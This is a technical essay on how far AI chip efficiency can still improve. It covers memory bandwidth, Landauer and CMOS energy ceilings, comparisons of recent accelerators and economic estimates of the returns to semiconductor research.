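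Sparsity has a similar trade-off. The H100 can double its speed if two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are zero, because it skips them. Skipping three of four would double the speed again but leave half as many weights to store what the model has learned. The H100's figure of 4,000 trillion operations assumes half the weights are zero. For a model without those zeros, the gain since 2012 is about 500-fold.

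### Amdahl's law and the cost of moving data

Faster arithmetic also helps less as other costs take over. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, of which a fraction p goes on arithmetic. If the arithmetic becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the task takes (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall gain is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967.

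Suppose a task spends 60 per cent of its time on arithmetic and 40 per cent on moving data. If the arithmetic becomes ten times faster, the task takes 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 of the original time and runs 2.2 times as fast. Moving data now takes up 87 per cent of the time, so a second tenfold improvement in arithmetic would add only 13 per cent to the speed. Real chips can compute and fetch data at the same time. If the two overlapped perfectly, the first improvement would speed up the task by a factor of only 1.5, because the chip would then be waiting for data. The energy used for arithmetic and for moving data still adds up when they overlap, so the law applies directly to energy.

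According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much as about 530 operations at 0.15 picojoules each. If the chip uses each number it fetches in n operations, the energy per operation is 0.15 + 80/n picojoules.

| Operations per number fetched | Energy per operation (picojoules) | With arithmetic ten times cheaper | Gain |
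|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.15 | 40.02 | less than 1% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.2× |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 2.4× |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 6.9× |

A chatbot serving one user is in the first row, because for each piece of text it generates, the chip fetches every weight and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. If the chip serves 50 users together, it uses each weight it fetches in 100 operations. Training reuses each number far more often.

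Designers can also save energy by keeping data closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from external memory, 50 from a large memory on the chip and 5 from a small memory next to the multiplier. Even reading from the nearest memory takes more energy than a 32-bit multiplication. Shorter numbers were especially valuable because they reduced the energy needed for both arithmetic and data movement.

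Nvidia's 4-bit test chip suggests how efficient arithmetic alone can be. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule at its lowest voltage when half of its inputs were zero. Dally gives a figure of 9 trillion per joule for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers. But the test chip covered only 0.15 square millimetres, and an H100 also has to power external memory and links to other chips.

Speed has the same problem. The H100's memory delivers about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second, so the chip has to use each one in about 590 operations to keep its arithmetic units busy. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth doubles every four years, while Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 2.3 years. At those rates, the operations needed per number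 fetched grow 3.6-fold in a decade. Epoch AI reports that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, often limits inference.

Chip companies have responded by buying more and better memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of arithmetic rose by almost 80 per cent. This has been expensive. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, while the processors themselves stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. Amdahl's law also applies to spending, so even if the processors became free, the components would cost only about 14 per cent less.

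### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to measure how much of the improvement in specialised chips comes from good design rather than better transistors. They used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 graphics chips to model how much a chip's performance should improve given its manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the model's prediction. If the result rises over time, designers are getting more out of the same physical resources.

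Bitcoin miners compute one fixed function over and over, and dedicated mining chips improved 510-fold in speed per square millimetre over about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of only 1.7 for design. The earlier move from ordinary processors to dedicated chips had brought roughly a thousandfold gain, but miners could make that move only once. A later algorithmic trick added 20 per cent, and it too could be used only once.

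Results for computer games were similar. Frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold between 65-nanometre and 16-nanometre graphics chips, but design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Most of the improvement came from adding parallel units, which needs more transistors. Dark silicon will eventually limit this approach too, as Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, points out. Design brought much larger gains in neural networks, up to sixfold on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure. The field was then only a few years old, and researchers were still finding better algorithms.

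There is also a mathematical reason to expect limits. Beyond some point, more hardware does not speed up a fixed computation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff represent a computation as a network of steps, each of which can start only when its inputs are ready. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, for example, takes at least ten rounds, because each round halves how many are left. One adder needs 1,023 steps and 512 adders need ten, but a 513th adder would not make the sum any faster.

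One study estimated how far each kind of chip could still improve by fitting a straight line and a logarithmic curve to the best chips so far. It extended both to a 5-nanometre process, which the industry roadmap then projected as the last.

| Type of chip | Speed gain so far | Projected further gain in speed | Projected further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
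| Graphics chips running games | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin miners | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

The projections depend heavily on the choice of curve, as their wide ranges show, and 5 nanometres was not the last process. The neural network projection covers only FPGAs, so later Nvidia chips cannot strictly refute it, but they improved much faster. From the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, 16-bit performance without sparsity rose eightfold, more than twice the upper projection, partly because the H100 uses more power. Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned that young fields are hard to predict, and their neural network data covered only four years.

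Their results look very different from Dally's. Measured in doublings, transistors supplied 92 per cent of the gain in Bitcoin chips but only 13 per cent of Nvidia's gain in inference. Part of the difference arises because Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit transistors with the gains from the parallel units that transistors make possible. But the two fields also differ, because Bitcoin's rules fix the calculation exactly, whereas AI developers could change theirs by using shorter numbers and dropping weights. Once those options run out, progress in AI chips should depend more heavily on transistors, as it did in mining, unless developers find new ways to change the calculation.

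### Is a slowdown visible?

Growth in performance per dollar shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI measured growth of 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent), and its *Trends in AI* still gave the same rate in November 2026. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49 per cent a year. Epoch AI's rougher estimate for the period since the early 2010s is lower, at 32 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

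This series is a useful test because it leaves out the gains from shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. For the same reason, the series wouldn't show those gains ending. From 2012 to 2024, halving the length of numbers three times, with throughput doubling each time, would have added about 19 per cent a year to the operations a user could run. The series could keep growing at 49 per cent a year while users lost most of that extra growth.

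Energy efficiency is a better test of the technology than price, which also depends on profit margins, and by that measure progress in Nvidia's main chips has slowed. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, according to Epoch AI, or 32 per cent more each year. The energy figures in *To Store or To Regenerate?* imply that the B200 is also about 32 times as efficient as the P100 of 2016 for 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 was therefore roughly 11 times as efficient as the P100, a gain of about 80 per cent a year from 2016 to 2020. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in those four years and could not repeat their largest saving. From the H100 to the B200, efficiency rose by about 27 per cent a year.

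Three or four chips are weak evidence of a trend, and other companies' chips may have done better. Epoch AI puts the long-run improvement for leading chips at roughly 40 per cent a year, but on the same page it gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is 29 per cent a year. The lower figure is close to Nvidia's recent rate. The gap between speed and efficiency also fits Fuchs and Wentzlaff's expectation that efficiency would improve more slowly than performance. Some of the extra speed has come from using more electricity. A leading AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts, compared with the H100's 700.

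## Physical calculations of the room left in CMOS

Physics can put bounds on how much CMOS can improve, while past trends cannot show where improvement will end. Every CMOS chip uses energy to switch transistors and charge wires, and both require a minimum amount of energy. Ho and colleagues added up those minimums to get their ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The result depends on six uncertain quantities, some of which they could only guess to within a factor of a hundred.

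### The Landauer limit

Most logic circuits discard information. When an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the inputs cannot be recovered from the output. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy a circuit must dissipate as heat when it loses information this way.

Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0, whatever it held before. The bit could have been in either of two states, and now it can be in only one. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the bit's entropy has fallen by k<sub>B</sub> ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. They gain it as heat, equal to the entropy times the absolute temperature T. At 300 kelvin (27°C), the least heat for erasing one bit is therefore

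E = k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 = 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules

The Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, allows about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule. Reversible circuits, which discard no information, are not subject to it, but they are outside the present paradigm.

A switch working at the Landauer limit would be useless because heat would keep flipping it. An energy barrier holds a stored bit in place, and the chance that thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E on any one try is roughly e<sup>-E/k<sub>B</sub>T</sup>. If the barrier is m times the Landauer limit, that chance is 1 in 2<sup>m</sup>. A barrier equal to the limit fails half the time, and one ten times as high fails about once in a thousand tries.

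If each of an H100's 80 billion transistors gets one chance to fail in every clock cycle, the chip has about 4.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> chances in a year, or about 2<sup>92</sup>. To expect no more than one error a year, its designers would need energy barriers about 92 times the Landauer limit, or 2.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules. Present CMOS circuits lose that stored energy as heat each time they switch. Ho and colleagues likewise say that reliable switching needs ten to a hundred times more energy than the limit.

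### The model term by term

Ho and colleagues add the energy that transistors and wires use in one 4-bit operation:

E = Q<sub>S</sub> × N<sub>T</sub> + C<sub>L</sub> × L × N × V<sup>2</sup>

They give each quantity the range of values that a chip designed purely for efficiency might reach.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q<sub>S</sub>, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-18</sup> joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
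| N<sub>T</sub>, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | Transistors in a 4-bit multiplier |
| C<sub>L</sub>, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> farads | Today's value, and a tenth of it |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of transistors |
| N, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Theory at the low end, the industry roadmap at the high end |

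The range for energy per switch is slightly wider than the published estimates, which run from 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules. Its lower end is about ten times the Landauer limit, so a chip that reached it would make errors constantly and have to use extra energy to correct them.

Ho and colleagues count switches by starting with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. Its 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits take 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can usually save some by optimizing a circuit as a whole. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure assumes that all of them switch and that control circuits need ten times as many transistors as the multiplier. The H100 supports that allowance, since it has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit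 operation it completes in a cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier alone would need.

The wire term comes from charging a wire and then discharging it, each of which turns half of C × V<sup>2</sup> into heat. Capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> farads since at least 2007, and the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use shows no fall in the next 15 years. A better insulator between the wires could reduce it by a factor of four at most. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also reduce it, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals, and wider spacing makes the chip larger. The tenfold reduction at the optimistic end would therefore need several difficult changes at once.

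Wire length depends on how small transistors can get. If all of an H100's power went into charging wires and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, each switch would charge about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between gates. Ho and colleagues assume this ratio will hold. The industry roadmap projects a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, which gives their upper figure of 190 nanometres. For the lower figure, they suppose that a gate could shrink to 0.5 nanometres, about the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal, and that a transistor would be five times as wide as the gate. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably stop at or before 0.7 nanometres, which would raise the lower figure only slightly.

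The factor of five is rough. The calculation behind it assumes a supply of 1 volt for the H100, and at 0.7 volts it would give about 490 nanometres of wire per switch. Subtracting the part of the H100's 700 watts that goes to transistors and memory would lower the estimate.

Voltage matters most because switching energy is proportional to its square. Theorists have shown that a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current. In studies of real circuits, energy per operation was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Ho and colleagues cite another analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

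### The result

If every quantity is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors use about 5.2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules per operation and wires about 5.5 × 10<sup>-17</sup>, so a chip could do 9.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times, treating each factor of ten as equally likely and allowing for possible links between capacitance, length and voltage. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations per joule. This is about half the midpoint figure because an operation uses a lot of energy whenever the draw for either transistors or wires is high, even if the other is low.

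The standard deviation was about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so roughly two thirds of the results should lie between 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so comparing it with this ceiling requires a conversion. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one:

4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> / 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> sixteen-bit operations per joule

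The H100 performs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> floating-point operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or nearly eight doublings. Ho and colleagues interpret this as a 50 per cent chance that efficiency gains will end before that point. Their summary of the work gives a likely range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

### Updating the comparison to 2026

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, performs 4,000 trillion operations per second with 16 bits, 17,500 trillion with 8 bits and 35,000 trillion with 4 bits, according to Nvidia's datasheet of June 2026. These figures do not rely on sparsity, unlike the 50,000 trillion that Nvidia advertises for inference.

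Rubin's power is less certain. The datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per chip in one system, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported that Nvidia had raised the rating to 2,300 watts to make the chip faster. Microsoft's rival chip does over 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second within 750 watts, according to Microsoft's *Maia 200*. But a Microsoft table reproduced in heise online's *Microsoft Azure* gives an estimated 880 watts for the same chip and 1,000 for Google's TPU v7.

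The table below gives each chip's stated peak speed divided by its power, in trillions of operations per joule. The number in brackets is the improvement left before the chip reaches the central ceiling for that number format.

| Chip and power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 1.4 (207×) | 2.9 (410×) | none |
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 2.2 (130×) | 9.7 (120×) | 19 (240×) |
| Rubin, 2,300 W | 1.7 (170×) | 7.6 (150×) | 15 (310×) |
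| Maia 200, 750 W | 1.7 (170×) | 6.8 (170×) | 14 (350×) |
| TPU v7, 1,000 W | 2.3 (130×) | 4.6 (250×) | none |

At 16 bits, Rubin is at most 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a small gain for four years of work, but Nvidia is no longer trying to improve 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, a gain of 28 to 36 per cent a year, in line with the longer trend.

The 4-bit figures leave more room than the original 207-fold, even though chips have improved, because each halving of the number length raises the assumed ceiling fourfold, while going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles Rubin's speed. If energy instead grew in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times as high, and the H100 would have had more than 800-fold room. The 4-bit comparison doesn't depend on how energy changes with precision, because the model was built for 4-bit operations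 and needs no conversion. It leaves about 240- to 310-fold room for Rubin.

All these figures are peak speeds, and a user may gain more or less than they suggest. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, compared the cloud company CoreWeave's early Rubin test results, which they had not verified, with their own measurements of Nvidia's previous generation. At ordinary response speeds, Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt as the GB300. Nvidia's advertised tenfold gain compares Rubin with an older system running year-old software.

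### Memory and voltage

The ceiling leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data from external memory. Ho and colleagues assume that wires across the whole chip are typically as long as those inside an arithmetic unit, which is reasonable for an upper bound but makes it optimistic. A 4-bit operation at the ceiling takes 0.21 femtojoules, while fetching a 4-bit number from external memory, at their figure of about 5 picojoules per bit, takes about 20,000 femtojoules.

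A Rubin chip at 1,800 watts uses about 51 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. The following table covers the case where arithmetic improves to the ceiling while memory stays the same.

| Operations per number fetched | Energy per operation (femtojoules) | Gain over Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.5× |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 23× |
| 100,000 | 0.41 | 120× |
| No external memory | 0.21 | 240× |

To keep its arithmetic units busy, Rubin has to use each 4-bit number it fetches from memory in about 800 operations. A workload with that much reuse would gain little from better arithmetic alone. At 5 picojoules per bit, running Rubin's memory at its full 22 terabytes per second would take 880 watts, about half the chip's power. The newest memory probably uses less than 5 picojoules per bit, but the calculation shows why memory has to improve too. Kaarsberg (2024), which presents a US Department of Energy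 roadmap, attributes the rise in chips' energy use between 2010 and 2020 to memory access, the end of Dennard scaling and the growth of AI.

To reduce memory traffic, Rubin can store each weight in about 3.1 bits and look up its full value just before multiplying, according to Ibarra and colleagues. The multiplication still uses 8 bits.

The voltage range is also optimistic. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, whereas the middle of the assumed range is 0.245 volts. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an industry paper, says that running below 0.3 volts at an acceptable speed will require a revolutionary transistor. About 60 per cent of the assumed range lies below 0.3 volts on the logarithmic scale used for the draws. Fixing the supply at 0.6 volts and leaving everything else at its midpoint cuts the ceiling by almost three quarters.

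Low voltage also makes leakage significant, and Ho and colleagues leave it out of their model. Omitting it is reasonable for a modern FinFET at normal voltage. But current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage, so at 0.1 volts even an ideal transistor that is off leaks at least 1/46 of its "on" current. If nine transistors sit idle for each one that switches, their combined leakage is about a fifth of the working transistor's current, and it flows for the whole clock cycle. Ho and colleagues do say that leakage is negligible only if voltages stay high enough, yet their most favourable results assume very low voltages and no leakage.

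### Roadmaps and other estimates

Much less room remains if the industry's projections are the best that CMOS can do. The roadmap's figures for 2037 are a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, a supply of 0.6 volts and no change in wire capacitance. With 300 wires per operation, the middle of the assumed range, the wire term alone comes to 4.1 femtojoules. That is about 12 times better than Rubin, compared with 240 times for the central estimate. The gain would be about 120-fold with 30 wires and almost nothing with 3,000.

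Ho and colleagues treat these projections as the pessimistic end of their range, since the roadmap describes what engineers expect to build by a certain date rather than a physical limit. But more recent plans give little reason to expect much closer spacing. The Belgian research centre imec expects the distance between gates to stop shrinking in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Stacking transistors could still shorten the wires between them, so the wire length per switch might keep falling after 2030. If chips improved by 40 per cent a year, room for a 12-fold improvement would last about seven years, and room for a 240-fold improvement about 16.

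Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) calculate a far higher bound in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it must erase at least eight bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, that gives 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10<sup>13</sup> they take as today's level.

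This is about 25,000 times the CMOS ceiling at the same precision. Two features of the CMOS model account for a factor of about 7,000. Its midpoint energy per switch is 60 times the Landauer limit, to make switching reliable, and an 8-bit operation takes about 1,200 switches rather than ten erasures. The rest of the gap comes mainly from wires and from the spread in the simulation. Nobody has shown how to build a multiplier that erases only ten bits, so the higher figure is better read as a bound on all irreversible computing than as a target for CMOS. Davidson and colleagues also give about two orders of magnitude for the present paradigm, but they take that figure from the 2023 estimate, so it is not independent confirmation.

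*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives an independent estimate that a server of its time was about three orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, if every transistor discards a bit. It calculates that this gap would close in less than 18 years at the historical rate of progress. However, the inputs it lists give a gap of only about 40-fold, because the calculation treats every transistor as erasing a bit in every computation, while a processor does many computations at once.

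A fairer calculation counts one possible erasure per transistor per clock cycle. An H100 uses 4.8 × 10<sup>-18</sup> joules per transistor per cycle, about 1,700 times the Landauer limit. If only a tenth of its transistors switch, each switch takes 4.8 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules, about 180 times the 2.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules needed for reliability. This is close to the 207-fold estimate, though partly by luck. The simple calculation leaves out the minimum energy needed for wires and memory, which would lower the ceiling, and the possibility that designers could reduce the number of switches, which would raise it.

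Earlier calculations of limits have not always held up. A 2005 paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, which Ho and colleagues cite, predicted that the technology of the time would reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin, though designed mainly for much shorter numbers, does about 18 billion at 1,800 watts. Frank gave no range of uncertainty, so it is hard to say whether Rubin refutes his prediction or whether the technology has changed too much since 2005 for the prediction to apply.

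### From an energy limit to a cost limit

An H100 costs $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that its electricity costs $3,000 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting the chip's price to $3,000 would reduce the total from $33,000 to $6,000, so each dollar would buy 5.5 times as much computing. Even if the chip were free, the user would still pay $3,000 for electricity, which would limit the gain to 11-fold.

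Beyond that point, only greater efficiency or cheaper electricity can raise FLOP per dollar. A chip as fast as the H100 and 207 times as efficient would use about $14.50 of electricity in five years. If it were also free, FLOP per dollar would be about 2,300 times the H100's, which is the limit within the paradigm at that electricity price. This limit is looser than the one on FLOP per joule because chip makers can cut prices as well as energy use. They could not reach it in practice, because every chip costs something to make.

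Electricity is still a small part of the cost of owning and running a chip. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that cost at $3.57 an hour for a Rubin chip. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 25 cents an hour, about 7 per cent of the total.

Energy efficiency can limit an AI company well before electricity makes up most of its costs, because a data centre often cannot get more power at any reasonable price. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that a site's fixed power budget determines how much it can produce and earn. Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers to replace older chips, but the arithmetic is sound. Once a site limited to 100 megawatts is using all its power, chips that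 are cheaper but no more efficient cannot increase its output. A TSMC executive quoted by Lammers (2025) said that energy efficiency now drives all the company's decisions.

Companies can still add computing power by building more sites. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the central estimate of the ceiling, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10<sup>35</sup> 16-bit operations. That is roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

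## Statistics of research effort and chip progress

Physics limits how far chips can improve, but how quickly they could approach that limit depends on how much research each gain takes. Economists estimate this by comparing past growth in research with past growth in chip quality. The best-known estimates agree that each doubling of research has produced roughly five doublings of quality. That return is unusually high, even though each doubling of quality now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

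### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

Many models of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a steady percentage each year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. If the assumption is right, research productivity (yearly growth divided by research effort) stays constant.

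For chips, Bloom and colleagues measured quality by the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. That is a growth rate of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 per cent more transistors each year. They treated this rate as constant until 2014 instead of estimating it separately for each period, and pointed out that any recent slowdown would strengthen their result.

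Nobody has counted the people who worked on Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort from spending. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, including once well-known firms such as Fairchild, and divided each year's total by the average income of an American man with a college degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, although the companies spent some of it on laboratories and materials.

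By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate of transistor counts would also have risen 18-fold. It did not rise, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

### From two growth rates to a returns parameter

The usual model of this process has one equation:

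growth rate of A = θ × S × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is quality, S is research effort and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as quality rises. If β is 0, research never gets harder, and constant effort produces exponential growth in quality. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves research productivity.

Suppose quality grows at a constant rate g<sub>A</sub>. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too. A<sup>−β</sup> shrinks at the rate β × g<sub>A</sub>, so research effort has to grow at exactly that rate to make up for it:

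g<sub>S</sub> = β × g<sub>A</sub>, and therefore r = 1/β = g<sub>A</sub>/g<sub>S</sub>

The returns parameter r is thus the growth of quality divided by the growth of effort. For chips it is 35/7, or about 5, and β is about 0.2.

The same equation connects quality to all the research done so far. Since the growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, the equation can be rearranged as A<sup>β−1</sup> dA = θ S dt. Integrating both sides from a time when quality was close to zero gives A<sup>β</sup>/β = θR, where R is cumulative research. Hence

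A = constant × R<sup>r</sup>

With r at 5, doubling cumulative research multiplies quality by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, which is five doublings.

This figure describes the same history as the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers, though it sounds far more encouraging. If one doubling of research brings five doublings of quality, each doubling of quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/5</sup>, or 1.15. Each doubling therefore takes about 15 per cent more work than the one before. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and 15 per cent compounded 21 times is a factor of about 18. In the made-up example near the start, where every doubling took twice as much work as the last, r was only 1.

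Chips have a higher r than every other field for which Bloom and colleagues calculate β, except cotton on one of two measures, by which research became easier. For the American economy as a whole, they find that productivity grows by about 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity falls by about 5 per cent. This makes β more than 3 and r about 0.3, so doubling research brings only a third of a doubling in productivity. Their estimates for corn give an r of about 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because companies expanded their research so fast, which they did because better chips were worth the extra research.

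The model also implies that progress slows if research stops growing. If staff stayed at its 2014 level, cumulative research would increase by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, so the growth rate of transistor counts would halve in about 15 years.

### A second estimate of five

Tom Davidson estimated the returns to chip research in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured quality by FLOP per dollar and research input by cumulative spending on hardware research. His fit also gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending. He estimated that cumulative spending had recently grown by about 5 per cent a year, which implies that FLOP per dollar grows by about 25 per cent a year and doubles every 2.8 years.

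The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Both come from the history of one industry, and denser transistors were a major reason why computing got cheaper. Their methods are also nearly the same. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), Davidson divides the growth rate of output by that of input, and Bloom and colleagues do something close to this, so an error in the method would affect both results. The match also depends on which growth rates are paired. Davidson's output growth of 25 per cent divided by Bloom and colleagues' input growth of 6.8 per cent gives 3.7, while their output growth of 35 per cent divided by his input growth of 5 per cent gives 7.

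Bloom and colleagues measure research per year, whereas Davidson measures the running total. If yearly research has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the total grows at the same rate, so both measures give the same r. When yearly research suddenly speeds up, the growth rate of the total lags behind. Davidson calculates that if the growth rate of yearly spending jumped from 5 to 17 per cent, the growth rate of cumulative spending would take about eight years to pass 10 per cent.

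On Bloom and colleagues' trend, permanently doubling the number of researchers would therefore put chips about three doublings ahead of their old path after ten years. The other two of the five extra doublings would take decades. An AI workforce would have to grow very large, or keep growing, to exhaust the remaining room for improvement within a few years.

### Which research counts

A company such as IBM or Samsung does a lot of research that has nothing to do with Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways to exclude such research, using each firm's patents to judge how much of its work concerned semiconductors. This matters for Intel, for example, because semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of its patents in 1970 and only 8 per cent in 2010. The last column of the table divides 35 per cent by the growth of research.

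| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8× | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with conglomerates and firms focused on memory and similar chips at half weight | 11× | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All spending by chip firms, with the same half weights | 26× | 7.6% | 4.6 |
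| Intel only | 347× | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the easiest to set aside because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so the growth in its research mainly reflects its rise from a small new company to a large one. The other rows give values between 4.6 and 7.3. An earlier draft reported a much larger increase in research, of more than 75-fold, according to its abstract as quoted on the blog Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017). Over the same 43 years, that would make r about 3.5.

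Chip progress also draws on work outside the chip industry, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues reply that help from other fields would raise measured research productivity, so it cannot explain why productivity fell. This is a good defence of their main finding but not of r, because if outside research supplied part of the progress, doubling chip research alone would bring fewer than five doublings. The same problem stopped them from studying the price of light, because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all affected it.

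The estimate of r also depends on research done before 1971, which counts towards cumulative research. Steady growth of 6.8 per cent implies a starting stock worth about 15 years of work at the 1971 level. If the true stock was worth only five years, cumulative research has grown about 50-fold since 1971, and r is 3.8.

Research may take years to reach a product, but this delay doesn't change the estimate of r if research and chip quality both grow at steady rates, because shifting one series by five years leaves both growth rates the same. The delay does matter for predicting the effects of a sudden change. If new research takes five years to reach the factory, a tenfold increase in researchers would have no effect on chips for five years, however high r is.

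### Which progress counts

The choice of quality measure now makes a great deal of difference to the estimate of r. It mattered less while Dennard scaling lasted, because the main measures rose together. If cumulative research still grows by 5 per cent a year, as Davidson estimated in 2023, r is about 1.5 for logic density at the pace TSMC now plans, 5 to 7 for the energy efficiency of leading AI chips, and 8 for performance per dollar since 2023.

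It seems likely that the AI boom has made research grow faster than 5 per cent, which would lower all of these values but leave the differences between them. The highest value is also based on only a few years of prices. The return for density, the measure closest to the one Bloom and colleagues used, has fallen well below its long-run average.

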